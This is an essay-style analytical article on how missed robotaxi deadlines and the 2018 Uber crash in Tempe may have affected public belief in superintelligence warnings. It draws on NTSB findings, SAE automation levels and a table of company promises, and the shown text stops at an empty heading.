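# Self-driving car disappointment after 2018 and the public plausibility of superintelligence warnings

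## What was promised and what was feared before 2018

In the mid-2010s, car makers and technology companies promised robotaxis, meaning taxis with no human driver in the vehicle, within a few years. Over the same period, a few famous scientists and entrepreneurs warned about what might happen if nobody could control a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and over the next three years companies missed most of their robotaxi deadlines. Some commentators concluded that the industry had oversold AI as a whole. If the public concluded the same, the disappointment may also have made the warnings about superintelligence harder to believe, though this effect is hard to check.

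### Deep learning, and why cars looked close

In 2011, at an MIT panel chaired by the psychologist Steven Pinker, several of AI's founders were still complaining about decades of slow progress, according to MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011). Marvin Minsky, who had pioneered neural networks in the 1950s, wondered why there were no robots to send in to fix the Japanese reactors.

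Deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks and large amounts of training data, changed the mood. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of its leading researchers, explain the method in a review for *Nature*. A deep network learns its features from examples, whereas older image-recognition systems needed an engineer to decide which features of a picture mattered and write code to extract them. Each layer turns the output of the layer below into something slightly more abstract. The first typically responds to edges at particular places and angles, the second to arrangements of edges, and the third to parts of familiar objects. During training, a program measures how far the network's scores for a labelled picture are from the right answer. It then computes, for each adjustable number in the network (a "weight", of which there may be hundreds of millions), whether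 raising it a little would make the error larger or smaller, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. The program repeats this over many small batches of pictures until the error stops falling. The network can then usually label pictures it was not trained on.

In 2012 researchers tried such networks in the ImageNet competition, which used about a million web images in 1,000 classes, and almost halved the error rate of the best rival methods. LeCun and colleagues report that by 2015 convolutional networks, the variety suited to images, dominated almost all recognition tasks, and that Mobileye and NVIDIA were putting them into vision systems for cars. Tesla's Autopilot also used one, according to tutorial slides by LeCun (2015).

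Much of driving is looking, and machines had just become much better at it, so it is understandable that people inferred machines could learn to drive too. An NVIDIA demonstration then seemed to remove most of the remaining difficulty. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network to turn the pixels from one front-facing camera directly into steering commands. The network learned only from human drivers' steering angles, without being given labels for lane markings. Extra cameras supplied off-centre views, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back, so the network also learned to recover from drifting. By late March 2016, the team had collected about 72 hours of driving. A forerunner of the project, a small radio-controlled car, had averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. The new car steered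 itself about 98% of the time on a typical trip between two New Jersey towns, and it drove ten miles of the Garden State Parkway with no human intervention.

The 98% figure covers only steering and excludes lane changes and turns from one road into another. In their simulator tests, Bojarski and colleagues counted each human intervention as six seconds of human driving. At that rate, 98% means one intervention every five minutes, and a robotaxi has nobody on board to intervene. The researchers end by calling for more work on robustness and on ways to verify it.

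Most self-driving systems of the time weren't built end-to-end. *Arguing Machines* (2017), a paper on human supervision of AI in life-critical decisions, contrasts the end-to-end approach with modular engineering, where deep learning handles only the initial interpretation of the scene and other components do the rest. A driverless car can therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with deep learning, which makes it harder to treat the car as a test of the technique.

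### What "self-driving" meant

The term "self-driving" covered very different machines. The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which first issued its scale in 2014. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The level applies to whichever feature is engaged at the time, and it depends on the role the designers gave the human, regardless of how well the human performs it. Someone who stops watching the road under adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, is still the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, offers the rule of thumb that anyone who is supposed to be paying attention is driving.

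A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human constantly supervises. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* describes the higher levels. A Level 3 system does the driving but may request that the human take over, and it depends on the human responding properly. A Level 4 system can handle the driving even if the human doesn't respond, but only within set limits, such as a Waymo robotaxi's service area. A Level 5 system can drive on any road and in any conditions that a human driver could manage, and nobody sells such a car.

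Test cars are hard to place on this scale. A company may be developing a Level 4 system but still rely on a safety driver, a person paid to sit in the car and take over when the system fails. Safety on the street during testing therefore depends on a person's attention, as it does at Level 2.

The gap between Levels 4 and 5 also makes the promises hard to compare. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2018, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted that self-driving cars would handle "all modes of driving" by the end of 2019, which is close to a Level 5 claim (ScienceAlert). A company that planned a taxi service in one sunny suburb was promising far less. Headline writers did not distinguish between these kinds of promise. In 2015, for example, *The Guardian* told readers in a headline that they would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020 (Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*).

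### The warnings

Warnings about machines smarter than people reached a wide public in 2014, though speculation about such machines was much older. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that they could bring catastrophe unless people managed their development properly. In May the physicist Stephen Hawking, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote an article in *The Independent* with a headline about whether people were taking AI seriously enough. In October Musk told an MIT symposium that AI could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. Kedmey (2014) reported the remark in the *Time* article *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*.

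These warnings claim that superintelligence is possible, that it would be dangerous, and that it could come soon. Hawking and his co-authors argue that it is possible because no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain. The argument that it would be dangerous is that machines with superhuman intelligence might repeatedly improve their own design, and the long-term outcome would then depend on whether anyone can control them at all.

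The warnings differed widely on timing. The *Independent* article offers no forecast, only an analogy: if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly just tell them to call when they got here. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, Musk put the risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, or ten at most, in a comment that later disappeared from the website Edge. Mitchell cites surveys of researchers from 2016 and 2018 in which the median respondent gave human-level AI (a lower bar than superintelligence) a 50% chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2060, with a wide spread on both sides.

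Only the claim about timing depends directly on the pace of progress. The absence of robotaxis in 2020 doesn't affect the argument from physics or the argument about control, which concerns what would happen *if* a superintelligent machine existed. The sooner someone predicted superintelligence would arrive, the more a delay weakens their claim about timing. A five-year slip in a related technology is awkward for someone who predicted superintelligence within ten years, but barely matters to someone who predicted it for 2050.

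In practice, though, the people issuing the warnings and the journalists reporting them had already cited self-driving cars as evidence of AI's progress, which would make it hard to dismiss the cars as evidence if they stalled. Hawking and his co-authors put self-driving cars first in their list of recent landmarks showing how fast AI is moving, ahead of the computer that won at *Jeopardy!* and the assistants on people's phones. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* mentions the nearly two million miles that self-driving cars had covered on public roads immediately before it turns to the warnings of Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates.

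Musk excluded self-driving cars from his warnings about AI. His Edge comment expressly set aside narrow AI, which is built for one sort of task, and he returned to the distinction less than three weeks before the Tempe crash. Pinker had said on a podcast that if Musk were serious about the AI threat, he would stop building self-driving cars, which Pinker called the first kind of advanced AI that people would see. Musk replied that a car is narrow AI, and that general AI would have a million times more computing power and an open-ended goal, as Morris (2018) reported in *Fortune*. If Musk is right, trouble with self-driving cars would be almost no evidence about superintelligence, but it would seem to be evidence if the cars are an early form of advanced AI, as Pinker's remark implies.

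### AI winters

People in the field had worried about this kind of spillover long before. An "AI winter" is a period in which disappointment cuts funding for AI and confidence in it, and the best-known warning of one features driverless vehicles. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference panel at which the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott described a worst case for five years ahead. In it, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative collapses "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", Japan's rival programme goes nowhere, every start-up fails and large companies lose interest. Funding dries up for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. An Autonomous Land Vehicle was one of the Pentagon programme's three main applications, according to the Good Science Project's history of it.

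McDermott added that he thought neither this scenario nor a milder version of it very likely, a remark Mitchell omits when she quotes the passage. But by Mitchell's account, an AI winter began about five years later, and when she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. She attributes the collapse mainly to brittleness across the whole field, especially in expert systems, which followed rules supplied by human specialists and failed in unfamiliar situations. The failure of autonomous vehicles was at most one cause among several.

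The panel's speakers disagreed about whose disappointment counts. Roger Schank, also of Yale, called the press completely irrelevant and did not much care what the general public believed either. He was frightened that big companies would set up AI groups, the groups would underperform, and the companies' presidents would complain to people near the top of the Defense Department. On his account, an AI winter can come and go without the public changing its mind. Mitch Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, had just spent part of a week answering laypeople's questions about AI. He found that most of them made no distinction between AI and computers in general, and that exaggerated fears were the "flip side" of their exaggerated expectations. Their fears were about surveillance and lost jobs, not superintelligence, and he was reporting on one seminar. Still, if hopes and fears both rest on a belief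 that the machines are very capable, weakening that belief should lower both.

### The hypothesis in four links

Put together, this gives a causal chain:

1. Driverless cars disappoint.
2. People read the disappointment as a fact about AI, and not just about cars or car companies.
3. The public lowers its capability expectations, meaning its beliefs about what AI will be able to do and by when.
4. Warnings of near-term superintelligence lose plausibility.

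The chain holds only if all four links hold. If each link had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would have about a 24% chance. So it isn't enough to find that cars were late and that many people were unconcerned about superintelligence, because both could be true without being connected.

The first link can be tested by comparing records of what companies promised, at which level of automation and by what date, with what was on the road when that date arrived. A string of missed dates supports the link. The link would be weaker if the firm promises mostly concerned small Level 4 services that did open, or if few people had believed the dates.

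Two kinds of evidence bear on whether people generalised from cars to AI. One is what commentators wrote. TechTalks' *What is the AI winter?*, from November 2018, lists the "stupid mistakes" of self-driving cars among the limits of deep learning. This is the generalisation the hypothesis needs, but it comes from only one writer. The other kind is experiments in which people watch one algorithm fail and then judge a different one. Evidence that people mostly blamed Uber, the safety driver or the difficulty of roads would count against the link. A finding that the Tempe crash had causes outside the car's learned parts would not strictly count against it, since it would make the generalisation a mistake, but people could still have made it.

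If expectations of AI fell after 2018, polls that asked the same question before and after should show it. The question has to be about what AI will eventually do, because people can trust driverless cars less, or fear AI more, without expecting less of AI. A fall in willingness to ride in a robotaxi is therefore weak evidence. Flat or rising expectations would be strong but not conclusive evidence against the third link, because other news was raising expectations. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, had beaten the world's top Go player in 2017. Expectations might have risen faster without the disappointment over self-driving cars, and a simple before-and-after poll can't rule that out.

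The last link requires people who dismissed the warnings *because* they had come to expect less of AI, and who would otherwise have taken them seriously. Dismissals alone are easy to find. Reese, writing in *Entrepreneur*, quotes Musk's deleted comment and answers that the human-like AI of the movies is a century or more away. Surveys could support the link by showing that the same people who pushed their predicted dates back also grew less worried. The link would be weaker if most people already regarded superintelligence as science fiction before 2018, since disappointment with the cars could then have changed few minds, or if most people never thought about it until a pollster asked.

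## The Uber test-car crash in Tempe and its causes

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. She died at the scene. Uber's self-driving division had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, which had been in control for about 19 minutes. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel.

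The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The board is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Uber gave it the car's data, so the report can show what the system computed from moment to moment.

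### How the car lost track of her

The system watched the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the case file, the system labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of objects with that label and from the object's tracking history, meaning its previously detected locations. An object labelled a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, was normally assigned the goal of driving along that lane.

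This method failed when an object's label changed, because the system then ignored the object's tracking history and predicted its path as though it had just appeared. Uber's engineers had also programmed the system to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the system could infer from a person's movement that they were crossing, but only if it kept labelling them a pedestrian. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

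With Herzberg, the label kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
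| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer around it; the system recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
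| 0 | | Impact at 39 mph |

Herzberg was walking from left to right across the car's path the whole time. The system had to compare her successive positions to detect this, but it discarded the earlier ones whenever it changed her label. It never labelled her a pedestrian. When a label lasted for a moment, it was "vehicle" or "bicycle", and the system predicted that either would travel along its lane. So for about four seconds the system treated her as either stationary or moving parallel to the car.

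NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 gave slightly different figures from the final report. It put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact, at 43 mph, rather than 5.6 seconds and 44 mph, and the recognition of an emergency at 1.3 seconds rather than 1.2. It gave the threshold for emergency braking as 6.5 m/s², which the final report corrects to 7 m/s². It also described the system as not designed to alert the safety driver, but according to the final report, the system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

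### Enough time to stop

The radar detected Herzberg early enough. At 43 mph a car travels about 19.2 metres a second, so in 5.6 seconds it covers about 108 metres. The distance $d$ that it needs to stop from speed $v$ at a constant deceleration $a$ is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.2^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 26 \text{ metres}$$

where 7 m/s² is the hardest braking that Uber allowed its system. The car had about four times as much road as it needed.

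That slightly overstates what the system could do, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Deceleration could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so braking took 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum Uber allowed. This lengthened the stopping distance to about 39 metres, or two seconds of travel at the car's speed before braking. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would still have left enough room to stop. By 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left, the car could no longer stop within Uber's limits.

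Even then it didn't brake hard. Uber's system treated any situation that called for braking beyond those limits as an emergency, and in an emergency it suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver was supposed to take over, but the system gave no alert when the second began. Afterwards, the car would brake if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, and it would never brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Uber told investigators that it had wanted to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres.

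Suppressing braking for one second probably had little effect on the car's speed at impact. If the car had started to brake 1.2 seconds before impact, the jerk limit would have left it travelling at about 35 mph when it reached Herzberg, instead of 39. Under the looser jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been travelling at about 23 mph, which would have given her a much better chance. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that the system lost most of its opportunity before the emergency, while it was mispredicting her path.

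The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, City Safety, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's own system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. City Safety braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, slowing the car enough for her to walk clear in 17 of the simulations. In the other three, the car hit her at under 10 mph.

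The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But the NTSB also cites a closed-course test in which Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove the same model of car at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. An ordinary driver-assistance feature might well have saved Herzberg, though the car's far more ambitious system did not.

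### The safety driver and the company

Uber was relying on Vasquez to handle whatever its system could not. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. An in-car camera recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

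The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. Investigators who went back at the same hour found that the streetlights lit her route well enough, although the preliminary report had described that stretch of road as not directly lit. A police officer driving the same car slowly towards the spot could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet (194 metres), though Herzberg becomes visible in the car's video only about two seconds before impact.

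The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The board called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. People get worse at catching a system's failures as it becomes more reliable, so a safety driver is least dependable when the system rarely fails but still needs supervision.

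Uber had weakened human monitoring of its test cars before the crash. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could run more cars. Supervisors had video of their drivers but seldom looked at it, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed the video of Vasquez, the safety driver in the crash. Uber knew that phone use was a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them.

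The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of protection against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also managed safety.

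The NTSB also named two contributing factors outside Uber. Herzberg had crossed the road outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgment impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's transport department had supervised testing too loosely. The state did not require companies to apply if they tested with someone in the car. It suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but 20 months later it still allowed other companies to test as Uber had.

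The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had published only voluntary guidance. It invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, although 62 held testing permits in California alone. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and review them, and that Arizona require companies to apply before testing. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, refused to call the crash an accident, saying that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place".

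In the coverage of the crash's legal aftermath, the only conviction was Vasquez's. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, a felony that carries at least a year in prison, according to the television station KTNV. Billeaud and Snow (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, and under the plea agreement the offence becomes a misdemeanour if she completes the probation.

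Her lawyers argued that she was reading Uber's staff messaging app while the show played, Fox News reported. In 2018 she had instead told investigators that she was attending to the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her log events, but the tablet had recorded no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. The streaming records prove that the show was playing, not that she was watching it. If the lawyers were right, her work partly caused the distraction, which would make Uber look worse, but she still wasn't watching the road.

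### What the crash revealed about deep learning

Judging AI by the crash makes sense only if the car's learned parts caused it. The most likely cause among those parts is the labelling of objects. A woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night combines two of the system's categories, and the system never labelled her correctly or even consistently. Systems that learn from examples are known to struggle with unusual combinations, so the failure at least resembles a failure of deep learning.

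The NTSB did not establish that the crash was a machine-learning failure. Its final report mentions machine learning only in passing, as a reason to expect errors during development, and does not identify which parts of Uber's system were learned or explain why the labels changed. The report is also inconsistent about why the system did not label Herzberg a pedestrian. One passage attributes this to the absence of a crosswalk, which would make it largely a consequence of how Uber designed the system. Another treats the wrong label and the missing allowance for jaywalking as separate problems.

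Responsibility for the later failures is easier to assign. The car's sensors had detected something in the road from more than 100 metres away. If the system had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions, it could have calculated that she was moving towards the car's lane, even without identifying her as a person. Discarding those positions and leaving out people who cross mid-block were both design choices. Uber almost certainly knew that people crossed this way, since its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers regularly met jaywalkers, and it trained those drivers to expect them.

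Uber's later changes support this reading. It made the system keep an object's tracking history when the label changed, and include crossing anywhere among pedestrians' possible goals. When Uber replayed the crash's sensor data through its September 2018 software, the system labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This was the company's own test on a case its engineers already knew, and the software included other changes too, so the result doesn't show how much each change helped. Still, about six months of engineering was enough to handle her case, which makes it unlikely that the crash exposed a fundamental limit of the technology.

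Action suppression provides a better argument for blaming perception. Uber suppressed braking because it didn't trust its system to distinguish real hazards from false alarms. Waiting to confirm a hazard prevents needless braking, which can cause other drivers to hit the car, but the delay may also cause the car to run someone over. Companies can escape this trade-off only with more accurate perception. On this view, Uber's badly designed emergency response was partly a result of the limits of machine perception at the time.

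Uber reported that false alarms did not increase after it dropped the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. That test was too easy to show whether the system could do without the suppression, and Uber later sold the self-driving unit. The crash is some evidence that one company's perception system wasn't ready to drive unsupervised in 2018, though its status as a test system already implied that. It is much weaker evidence about how far deep learning could go. The NTSB's view was that developers should expect such systems to fail, and that the danger depends on the safeguards around them. But a safety board's job is to look for missing safeguards, and nobody had asked the NTSB to judge the prospects of AI.

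### How the news described it

Most people learned about the crash from the news. When the preliminary report came out in May 2018, headlines gave readers two different impressions of the car. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) and *Feds*, from the Arizona public broadcaster AZPM, both reported that the car saw Herzberg but did not brake. Digital Trends' headline about the same report was *Uber’s car did not recognize pedestrian in fatal Arizona crash, report says*. Both versions were accurate but incomplete, because the sensors detected an object but the software never identified it as a person.

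The two accounts of the crash suggest different culprits. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian sounds like a limitation of AI. The stories in which the car detected her also reported that automatic braking was disabled, which sounds like a company's decision. That was a simplification, because Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking but its own system could still brake, up to a limit and after a delay. This became clear only with the final report. The preliminary report was three and a half pages long and left many questions unanswered, as Eno Center for Transportation's *Three Takeaways from NTSB’s Preliminary Report on the First Fatal Automated Vehicle* (2018) pointed out that month.

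By November 2019 press coverage had shifted its emphasis towards management and regulation. Heavy Duty Trucking led with the board's phrase about Uber's inadequate safety culture. Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber’s Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing* stressed weak federal and state oversight, though it also reported the investigators' view that the challenges of self-driving remained unsolved. Both are trade publications, and a handful of stories can't show what most people read or remembered. Still, the detailed case against Uber's management came 20 months after the crash. By then some commentators had cited the crash in forecasting an AI winter, and AAA, the motoring organisation, had polled drivers about whether they would ride in a self-driving car.

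Herzberg's death drew attention because a computer was driving. The scale of the harm had little to do with it, since the NTSB told the Senate Commerce Committee that 36,560 people died on American highways in 2018, most of them in crashes linked to human error. The description of the crash as one caused by a computer driver persisted longer than the findings about Uber's safeguards. In 2023 the Associated Press story in The Independent still called it the first fatal collision involving a "fully autonomous car", although Uber had never meant this car to drive without a person ready to take over.

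## The robotaxi deadlines and what became of them

Uber kept a safety driver in its test cars because it did not trust them to drive alone. But by March 2018, several other companies had told investors or customers when their cars would drive alone, and most of those dates fell between 2017 and 2021.

### Ten promises

Musk set the best-known deadlines. In December 2015 he said that Tesla was about two years from complete autonomy, by which he meant a car less likely to crash than a human driver. He added that regulators would need about another year, and in some places five or more (Korosec 2015, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*). Inverse reported that in October 2016 he set a goal of demonstrating, by the end of 2017, a Tesla that could drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square and park itself without anyone touching the controls. In April 2019 he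 promised investors a million robotaxis by the following year, in a presentation that Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes at length.

Three more promises are on record in the words of the people who made them. Ford (2016) announced its target date in a press release. John Zimmer, who co-founded Lyft, gave a date for the company in his September 2016 essay, *Lyft Co-Founder*. GM's president, Dan Ammann, gave analysts a date in November 2017, on the condition that progress continued at its current rate, according to SupplyChainBrain.

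The other deadlines come from second-hand accounts. Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019), a reprint from *The Economist*, describes Waymo's commitment. GearBrain's *We're halfway through 2020, so where is my self-driving car?* (2020) describes Audi's commitment and Daimler and Bosch's joint plan. Baidu, the Chinese search company, announced its target when it set up a self-driving unit in December 2015. Quotation marks in the table show a speaker's or company's own words.

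| Who and when | Promise | Kind | Due | Outcome by late 2026 | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk (Tesla), Dec 2015 | "we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Product | Dec 2017 | First rides with no Tesla employee on board in Jan 2026, in one city | 8 years |
| Baidu, Dec 2015 | Self-driving vehicles on the road within three years | Product | End of 2018 | Minibuses on closed routes in 2018; paid taxis with no staff on board from Aug 2022 | 3½ years, for taxis |
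| Ford, Aug 2016 | "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation in 2021" | Service | End of 2021 | Ford closed its driverless venture in 2022 | Never arrived |
| Zimmer (Lyft), Sept 2016 | Driverless fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | Service | Sept 2021 | People still drive most Lyft rides | 5 years so far |
| Musk (Tesla), Oct 2016 | A drive "all the way from L.A. to New York" | Demonstration | End of 2017 | Tesla had not attempted it by July 2020 | At least 2½ years |
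| Audi, about 2017 | Level 3 driving in slow highway traffic, in the A8 | Product | 2018 | Audi gave up on it for that model in April 2020 | Never arrived |
| GM, Nov 2017 | Ready to deploy "at large scale in the most complex environments, in 2019" | Service | End of 2019 | Small paid service in June 2022; GM stopped funding it in Dec 2024 | 2½ years, and never at scale |
| Waymo, 2018 | Driverless taxis in Phoenix | Service | End of 2018 | Open to the public in part of the area from Oct 2020 | 21 months |
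| Daimler and Bosch, 2018 | Autonomous taxis in Silicon Valley | Service | 2019 | A trial began in San Jose in Dec 2019 | Only the trial arrived |
| Musk (Tesla), April 2019 | "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis" | Service | End of 2020 | None by the deadline; still far short of a million | Nearly 6 years so far |

None of these companies had a driverless taxi service open to the public by the date it gave. Those that opened one later usually took two or three times as long as they had said. GM predicted about two years and took four and a half. Waymo took 33 months instead of 12, counting from the start of 2018. Musk took about five times as long as he said. These ratios understate the industry's delays because they leave out the companies that gave up.

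The record supports the first step in the argument, that driverless cars disappointed. It also shows that some of the firm promises were ambitious when companies made them, rather than promises of small services that headline writers inflated. Waymo did promise a small service, but Ford wrote "high-volume" in its own press release, and Ammann talked about large scale and the most complex environments. GM also told investors that the cars would carry no human backup driver, according to Auto Service World's *GM eyes 2019 for autonomous vehicles*.

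Most of the companies managed to run trials, but they had promised more than that. Daimler and Bosch put their cars on the streets of San Jose in 2019. Cruise, GM's self-driving division, had driven its own employees around San Francisco since 2017, with safety drivers at the wheel. Lyft had provided 40,000 rides in self-driving cars in Las Vegas by May 2019, The Ringer reported, also with a person in the driver's seat. But a taxi with an employee at the wheel saves no wages, and 40,000 rides is less than 0.01% of the half a billion that Lyft was providing each year.

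### Why companies named dates

GM's investor presentation shows why an early launch date was valuable to the company. GM collected an average of about $30,000 per vehicle, mostly from the initial sale. Ammann said that one self-driving car could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its lifetime, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017). He called the business one of the biggest opportunities since the creation of the internet, Fortune (2017) reported. Shareholders will pay much more for that prospect if it is two years away than if it is fifteen, and still more if they think GM will beat its rivals.

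Uber and Lyft needed the prospect of driverless cars even more. Both were losing money on rides with human drivers when they went public in spring 2019, and removing the driver was their most obvious route to profit. Mike Ramsey, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told The Ringer that companies with no clear path to profitability look for a technology to supply one. He attributed some of the forecasts to wishful thinking rather than publicity.

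The established car makers were afraid of being left behind. Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* quotes Max Warburton, an analyst at Bernstein Research, who wrote that people had told car executives "day in and day out" that they were dinosaurs, and that this had worn them down. A company that said "perhaps in the 2030s" when Google was planning for 2020 would have fit that description.

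A near launch date probably helped with hiring too, since engineers would rather join a project that is about to ship. Ford announced its 2021 car together with plans to double its Silicon Valley staff, the purchase of a machine-learning company and deals with three other firms. Uber paid $680 million for Otto, a start-up working on self-driving trucks, and the purchase brought a legal battle with Google over stolen sensor technology.

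Tesla had a further reason, because it was selling the feature in advance and buyers had to believe it would arrive while they still owned the car. When Musk announced in October 2016 that every new Tesla would have the hardware for full self-driving, he priced the package at $8,000 and said the software was still in testing, according to Reuters. Tesla called the option "Full Self-Driving Capability" while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, as Deccan Chronicle (2019) pointed out. In April 2019 the self-driving computer cost $5,000, or $7,000 for buyers who waited until after delivery, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year*.

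At the same event, Tesla estimated that an owner could make $30,000 a year in gross profit by renting the car out as a robotaxi. When asked about some of the figures on his slides, Musk replied, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there". The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) reprinted the remark.

Loose vocabulary made all this easier. In December 2015 Musk promised "level 4" autonomy, the top level on the scale of the federal regulator, NHTSA, meaning a car that could drive itself on any trip. Eight months later Ford promised "SAE level 4", which allows the car to stay within a limited area. A reader who noticed only the number would have thought Musk and Ford were promising the same thing. Journalists used terms loosely too. An otherwise sceptical article in The Ringer counted Lyft's Las Vegas trips as rides in driverless cars and mentioned the human drivers only in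 the next sentence.

### What an outsider could check

Most claims about AI are hard for a layperson to judge. Few people can say whether a lower error rate on a set of test images matters, or whether a program that wins at Go is a step towards general intelligence. But anyone can check a promise that taxis will arrive with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of 2020, and for many people it may have been the only forecast about AI they could judge for themselves.

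Musk's promise was still somewhat ambiguous. Right after promising a million robotaxis, he spoke of a million *cars* with full self-driving, which could mean cars with the right computer and cameras rather than working taxis. He also divided the goal into stages: the system would have all its features by the end of 2019, Tesla would consider it safe without supervision by mid-2020, and regulators would approve it in some places by the end of 2020. A company can claim to have reached the first stage long before its cars can carry passengers without a driver.

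Partial success was harder to verify than failure. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2021) listed questions for reporters to ask any company that claimed to have driverless cars, including whether an employee was on board, whether somebody could intervene remotely and how many cars that person watched, whether a second car followed, and at what hours, in what weather and on which streets the system worked. In December 2020, for example, Cruise announced fully driverless tests in San Francisco, but each car had an employee in the passenger seat who could stop it.

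This made the public's test of the technology lopsided. A person in Ohio in 2021 would have seen no robotaxis on the street whether or not anyone had built one. The evidence that the technology worked was in one suburb of Phoenix, and interpreting it required answering a list of questions.

### The retreat

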